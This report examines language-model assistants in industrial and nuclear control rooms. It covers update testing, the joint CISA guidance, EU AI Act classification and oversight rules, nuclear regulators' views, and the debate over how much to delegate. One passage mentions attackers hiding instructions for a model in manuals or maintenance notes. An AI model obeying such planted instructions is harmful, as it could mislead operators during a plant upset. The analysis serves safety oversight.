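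Changes outside the model can matter just as much. Alhazmi found that adding one number to the display changed what a model did. An owner should therefore treat a new prompt, different retrieved documents, another tool or a redesigned screen as an update, and record them all under one version number. If the supplier hosts the model, the contract has to forbid the supplier from replacing the version without notice, because the owner's test results may otherwise describe a system that is no longer running.

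According to IEC, the new IEC 61508 will include requirements on regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests to see whether a change has broken something. For a language model, the old and new versions' results have to be compared case by case. Suppose the old version misdiagnosed 10 of 100 simulated upsets, spread over many faults, and the new one misdiagnoses 5, all condenser failures. Average accuracy has risen from 90% to 95%, but the calculated risk of an accident from lost cooling may be much higher.

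Boring and colleagues suggest matching the testing effort to the risk, so that a minor update to an established model might need only a limited set of tests. But an owner cannot tell from a supplier's version number how answers will change at one plant, so it is hard to know which updates are minor. The owner could run the automated tests after every update and bring operators back to the simulator whenever an answer changes in a way that could affect a safety-relevant action. The old version would keep running until the new one had passed.

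Operators need to know about updates even if the new version is better. An operator who has learned over a year that the assistant is poor at electrical faults but reliable on pumps will check the electrical advice and accept the rest. If an update reverses this pattern, the operator will keep accepting pump advice that is now unreliable, and the earlier simulator results will overstate how many errors the operator catches.

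## Rules, official guidance and the dispute over how much to delegate

After working out how an assistant changes the risk, an owner still has to decide how much to let it do, and few binding rules settle that yet. The most detailed official advice is the December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies in the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand.

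### The joint guidance

The agencies group their advice under four principles. The last column applies each one to the distillation plant.

| Principle | What the agencies recommend | At the distillation plant |
|---|---|---|
| Understand AI | Learn how AI fails, and train staff to check its output and keep their manual skills | Operators practise a condenser fault with the assistant switched off |
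| Consider AI use in OT | Ask first whether established technology meets the need; protect plant data; demand openness from vendors | The owner tests whether a fault classifier alone would do the job |
| Establish governance and assurance | Assign responsibilities, test away from the live plant, and set a performance level below which the plant reverts to non-AI systems | The assistant runs on a simulator before it enters the control room |
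| Embed oversight and failsafe practices | Log inputs and outputs, involve people in critical actions, and plan for the AI's failure | Staff can remove the assistant without stopping the column |

Their firmest judgment is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. By safety they mean only protection from physical harm, so the judgment would cover a decision to trip the column, for example, but not a choice of feed rate made purely to save steam.

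One of the agencies' reasons applies to advice as much as to decisions. They point out that a hallucination gives operators false information to decide with, which can happen even if the model has no authority. Yet they also list recommendations to operators among the uses of AI in plants, without excluding language models. An operator at a plant that follows the guidance fully could therefore still base a safety decision on a hallucination.

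The agencies advise owners to "limit" AI control of equipment without a human in the loop, because of safety and delay, but do not call for a ban. They also warn that trouble can escalate before operators notice it. Where AI is changing the control logic, they recommend building in points where a person must step in. A safety threshold, a second sensor or a change in the plant's state could trigger these. For example, an agent adjusting the column's feed might have to stop and ask if the drum level fell below a set value or two level sensors disagreed.

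The agencies also want every AI-enabled process to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. They advise owners to cover AI failure, and how to bypass or replace the AI, in their safety and incident procedures. Owners should also seek contracts that let them switch AI features off and require vendors to report any sign that the AI can give improper advice.

The guidance relies heavily on people to catch the AI's mistakes, although the agencies warn that operators who depend on AI may miss critical information when the AI misses it, and may lose the skills to run equipment without it. Their main remedies are training, clear procedures and explanations of the AI's output, for which the evidence is mixed. In Skitka's experiments, telling students to verify every instruction made no significant difference, and the agencies call it an open question whether current explanation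 tools are adequate for operational technology. A more promising recommendation is that owners find out how often the AI raises false alarms compared with real faults, since operators learn from that ratio whether checking is worth their time.

All of this is voluntary. The agencies state that the document imposes no requirements and overrides no existing legal duty.

### What the EU AI Act covers

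The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but its rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An AI system can be high-risk if it is a safety component in the running of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift, that EU law already regulates and an outside body must assess.

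The EU AI Act's high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for critical infrastructure and a year later for products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and 2 August 2028 for products. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a briefing from 20 November, these dates are fixed, whether or not the technical standards are ready.

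If a supplier puts at least one unit of an assistant on the market before the start date, further units of the same type and model are exempt from the rules until the design changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Putting a new language model in the same product might count as a significant change, which would give suppliers a reason to delay updates, even though newer models tend to resist prompt injection better.

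It is harder to establish whether an assistant is a safety component at all. Under the amended definition, a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The supplier determines the intended purpose. Under a recital (an explanatory passage at the start of the law), systems meant solely for "user assistance" do not have a safety function. This seems to exempt most control room assistants under the first half of the definition, but not clearly under the second, because a confident wrong diagnosis could endanger people whatever the supplier intended.

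In May 2026, before the amendment, the Commission published examples to help suppliers and owners decide. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. No final version appears to have followed by early December. These are five of the European Commission's examples:

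| AI system | High-risk in the draft? | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Finds anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Yes | Monitors critical functions |
| Warns a grid control centre of a coming outage | No | One precaution among several, and it does not act by itself |
| Finds anomalies in grid data for an operator to check | No | Only adds to the information behind a decision |
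| Serves as a pressure sensor in a water network | Yes | Meets the definition of a safety component |
| Predicts when a gas pipeline needs maintenance | No | Separate safety systems keep working |

The first and third examples describe almost the same system. An assistant that explains grid alarms and suggests which loads to move could match either, so which one applies may depend largely on how the supplier words the assistant's purpose.

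The Commission reasons that a false outage warning does not create an outage. But an operator may switch loads because of a false warning, or overlook an outage that the system failed to report. The students in Skitka's experiment often made the second kind of mistake when their automated monitor gave no alert. The example is also hard to reconcile with another part of the draft, in which, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission holds that human involvement does not keep a system out of the high-risk class because only the intended purpose counts.

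*Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), by another law firm, McCann FitzGerald, describes a further condition in the draft. A system counts as high-risk infrastructure AI only if the organisation using it is a "critical entity", a formal designation under a separate EU directive. The same assistant could therefore be high-risk at one waterworks and not at another. Chemical production is not on the infrastructure list, so the Act would cover an assistant for the distillation column only through the rules on products, if at all.

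### Human oversight in the Act

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state.

The article also names automation bias. A supplier must enable the people overseeing the system to remain aware that they may rely on it too much, especially when it gives them information or recommendations. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes this as an attempt to de-bias human oversight and examines its legal implications.

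Awareness of automation bias is a modest aim, since explaining the bias to students in Skitka's study led them to follow fewer wrong instructions but did not reduce the number of events they missed. A supplier might meet the wording about awareness with a training course and an on-screen notice, and operators would still miss whatever the assistant left out. The requirement that oversight be effective may be stricter. A regulator could use it to ask how many wrong recommendations operators refuse in a simulator, though the article sets no such test.

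Suppliers and owners of assistants outside the high-risk class have a weaker duty, already in force, to support their staff's understanding of AI. The 2026 amendment makes clear that they need not guarantee any particular level of understanding.

### Nuclear plants and power grids

In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States (CNSC, ONR and NRC) jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. One of its examples is a plant owner who wants AI to help reactor operators make decisions. The regulators acknowledge that no specific standard covers this. They would expect the owner to collect the existing standards for control rooms, software and safety classification, find the gaps that AI leaves in them, and deal with the remaining risk, possibly by adding conventional equipment.

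One way to classify AI systems is by how much a failure would matter and how much autonomy the system has. Where a failure could seriously affect safety, the important distinction is whether people can verify the output before anyone acts on it. With more autonomous systems, a check may be possible in principle but not in a reasonable time. An assistant's classification can therefore change during a single upset. An operator who asks for advice early may have time to verify it, while one who asks late probably won't, even though the assistant has no more authority than before.

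The regulators also recommend the simplest technology that will do the job, because engineers can analyse its failures. They say some failures would have such serious consequences that using AI would be "very challenging to justify". But the paper is neither a requirement nor formal guidance, and approval by one of the three would not bind the others.

In the United States, the NRC reviewed its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides and concluded in October 2024 that they were generally sufficient for AI, though clarification might help in some areas. Nuclear Engineering International lists training and human factors among the gaps in the guides. It also lists digital advisers for radiation safety. Companies may want language models to support this work, but the guides imply that only certified professionals can do certain tasks.

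Fierce Network's opinion piece *Unregulated nuclear AI is here* accuses the NRC of contradicting itself by calling its rules sufficient while having none written for AI. The two are compatible, because a general rule about control room design can cover a new kind of display. In practice, this is difficult because each owner has to argue from general rules that a particular assistant is acceptable, and each reviewer has to judge that argument without a test designed for language models. In February 2025, NRC data scientist Matt Dennis said the agency was looking at more concise requirements, according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025).

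Anyone searching for the NRC's current position on artificial intelligence should know that the agency now calls it "super intelligence", or SI. According to the NRC's *Super Intelligence* page, an executive order of 29 September 2026 prompted the change. The new term covers the same technologies, so a document about SI may concern a fairly ordinary machine-learning program.

The Commission's draft examples address power-grid control rooms more directly than the Act does. In North America, decisions about voltage, switching and load belong to operators certified by NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the grid. An assistant can prepare these decisions but has no authority under this arrangement to make them.

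### Keep language models out of operational decisions

CISA and its partners come closest to this position, but only for safety decisions. One argument for extending it to other decisions in an upset is that advice can do harm even when it carries no authority. A wrong diagnosis of the condenser fault uses up the operator's thirteen minutes even if the operator eventually rejects it.

Simpler tools may also do the work better. In Kim's test, a basic statistical classifier was right more often than the language models' average, even after the models had seen its answer. Engineers can test a classifier with six possible answers far more thoroughly than an assistant that can give almost any answer. The classifier also doesn't read manuals or maintenance notes, so an attacker cannot hide instructions for it there. Between upsets, the owner could still use language models for training, writing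 reports and searching documents.

The strongest evidence against this position would be a trial in which working operators, in a full plant simulator, controlled more upsets with an assistant that gave wrong advice at a realistic rate than with good displays and a classifier. Nobody appears to have run such a trial, so for now the position rests partly on a lack of evidence. If assistants do help, following this position will lead to some plant trips, or worse, that an assistant could have prevented.

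### Let them advise while people decide

In Hildebrandt's design for a nuclear control room, AI agents read plant data and discuss it, and a named person makes the decision. Mermer and colleagues plan a similar system at CERN, in which the operator would have to confirm every command.

Operators often have information that the model lacks. They may know that a contractor is working on the spare pump, or hear over the radio that the cooling-water line is leaking. They can also refuse a senseless instruction that an automatic system would carry out. In the formaldehyde experiment, a recommender that was not a language model helped people respond faster to simple faults while leaving them in control. An operator who catches only 40% of wrong recommendations still prevents 40% of the harm they would have done, which is a net benefit unless refusing good advice does more harm.

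This arrangement is also the most likely to give owners false comfort. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic research institute in Germany, warns in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea". The arrangement would be hard to defend if operators in alarm floods accepted wrong advice nearly as often as right advice, because their approval would then add delay and a signature but hardly any protection. No experiment has measured these acceptance rates with language model assistants and professional control room operators.

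### Let agents act within checked limits

The researchers and companies building such systems make their case mostly by demonstration. Alhazmi let language models act on a simulated chemical plant, Vyas and Mercangöz put a digital twin or fixed rules between the agent and the plant, and Honeywell sells a platform that makes some decisions automatically.

The argument against requiring human approval is that people are too slow, or too few, to check commands effectively. A failed reflux pump trips the distillation plant in less than seven minutes. Starting the spare is simple and easy to reverse, but waiting for a supervisor's approval could use up the time in which the command would work. Recommendations can also arrive faster than one operator can check them. Software can test every command against the same limits at any hour.

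In simulation, Claude Sonnet 5 prevented every trip in Alhazmi's tests, and the best arrangements in Vyas and Mercangöz's tests prevented most of the stops that occurred without an agent. But Vyas and Mercangöz's comparison was with an unattended plant, so it doesn't show that an agent does better than a trained operator.

Evidence that ordinary automation does just as well would weaken this position most, and Alhazmi has already found that a fixed table of rules prevented the same trips as Sonnet 5. Supporters can answer that a language model's advantage is in handling faults for which nobody wrote a rule. But the digital twin used to check the agent is least likely to include those faults, so the check would be weakest where the agent is most useful. A fair test would use faults that neither the people who wrote the rules nor those who built the twin had seen.

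People who would ban assistants from these decisions and people who would let them act both doubt the middle position, because they don't expect an operator to check much advice during an upset. They disagree about whether software can do the checking instead.

### Who answers for an approved action

None of the documents described here explicitly states who is responsible if the assistant recommends more reflux, the operator approves the command, and the reflux drum empties.

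CISA and its partners write that "humans are responsible for functional safety", which rules out blaming the software but leaves open which humans are responsible. They advise owners to define the roles of data owners, model developers and users in advance, partly to avoid confusion over liability after an incident.

In nuclear power, the licence holder has to show that it controls the risks of its plant, and nothing in the joint paper by CNSC, ONR and NRC suggests that an operator's approval would shift that duty. But the three regulators write that, once a machine takes part in decisions, the human "may or may not be responsible for the behaviour of the machine", and that this could have profound effects on how reactor operators are licensed.

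Under the AI Act's oversight article, the supplier builds in some oversight measures and identifies others for the owner to carry out. The operator must be able to reject the system's output, but the article does not assign blame or make the operator liable for accepting it. People injured by a faulty assistant may have a claim under the EU's new directive on defective products, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in Austria*. A court might then have to decide whether one piece of bad advice from a system known to be wrong sometimes amounts to a defect.

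An operator's approval of a command is weak evidence of fault if the operator had no real chance to refuse. The owner decides how many people are on shift and whether rejecting a command takes one click or a form. The supplier decides whether the screen shows relevant readings, such as a falling drum level, beside the recommendation. To judge the operator fairly, an investigator would need to know what was on the screen, how old the readings were and how many seconds passed before the click. If the log records only the approval, investigators can see the operator's part in the accident but not the owner's or the supplier's.
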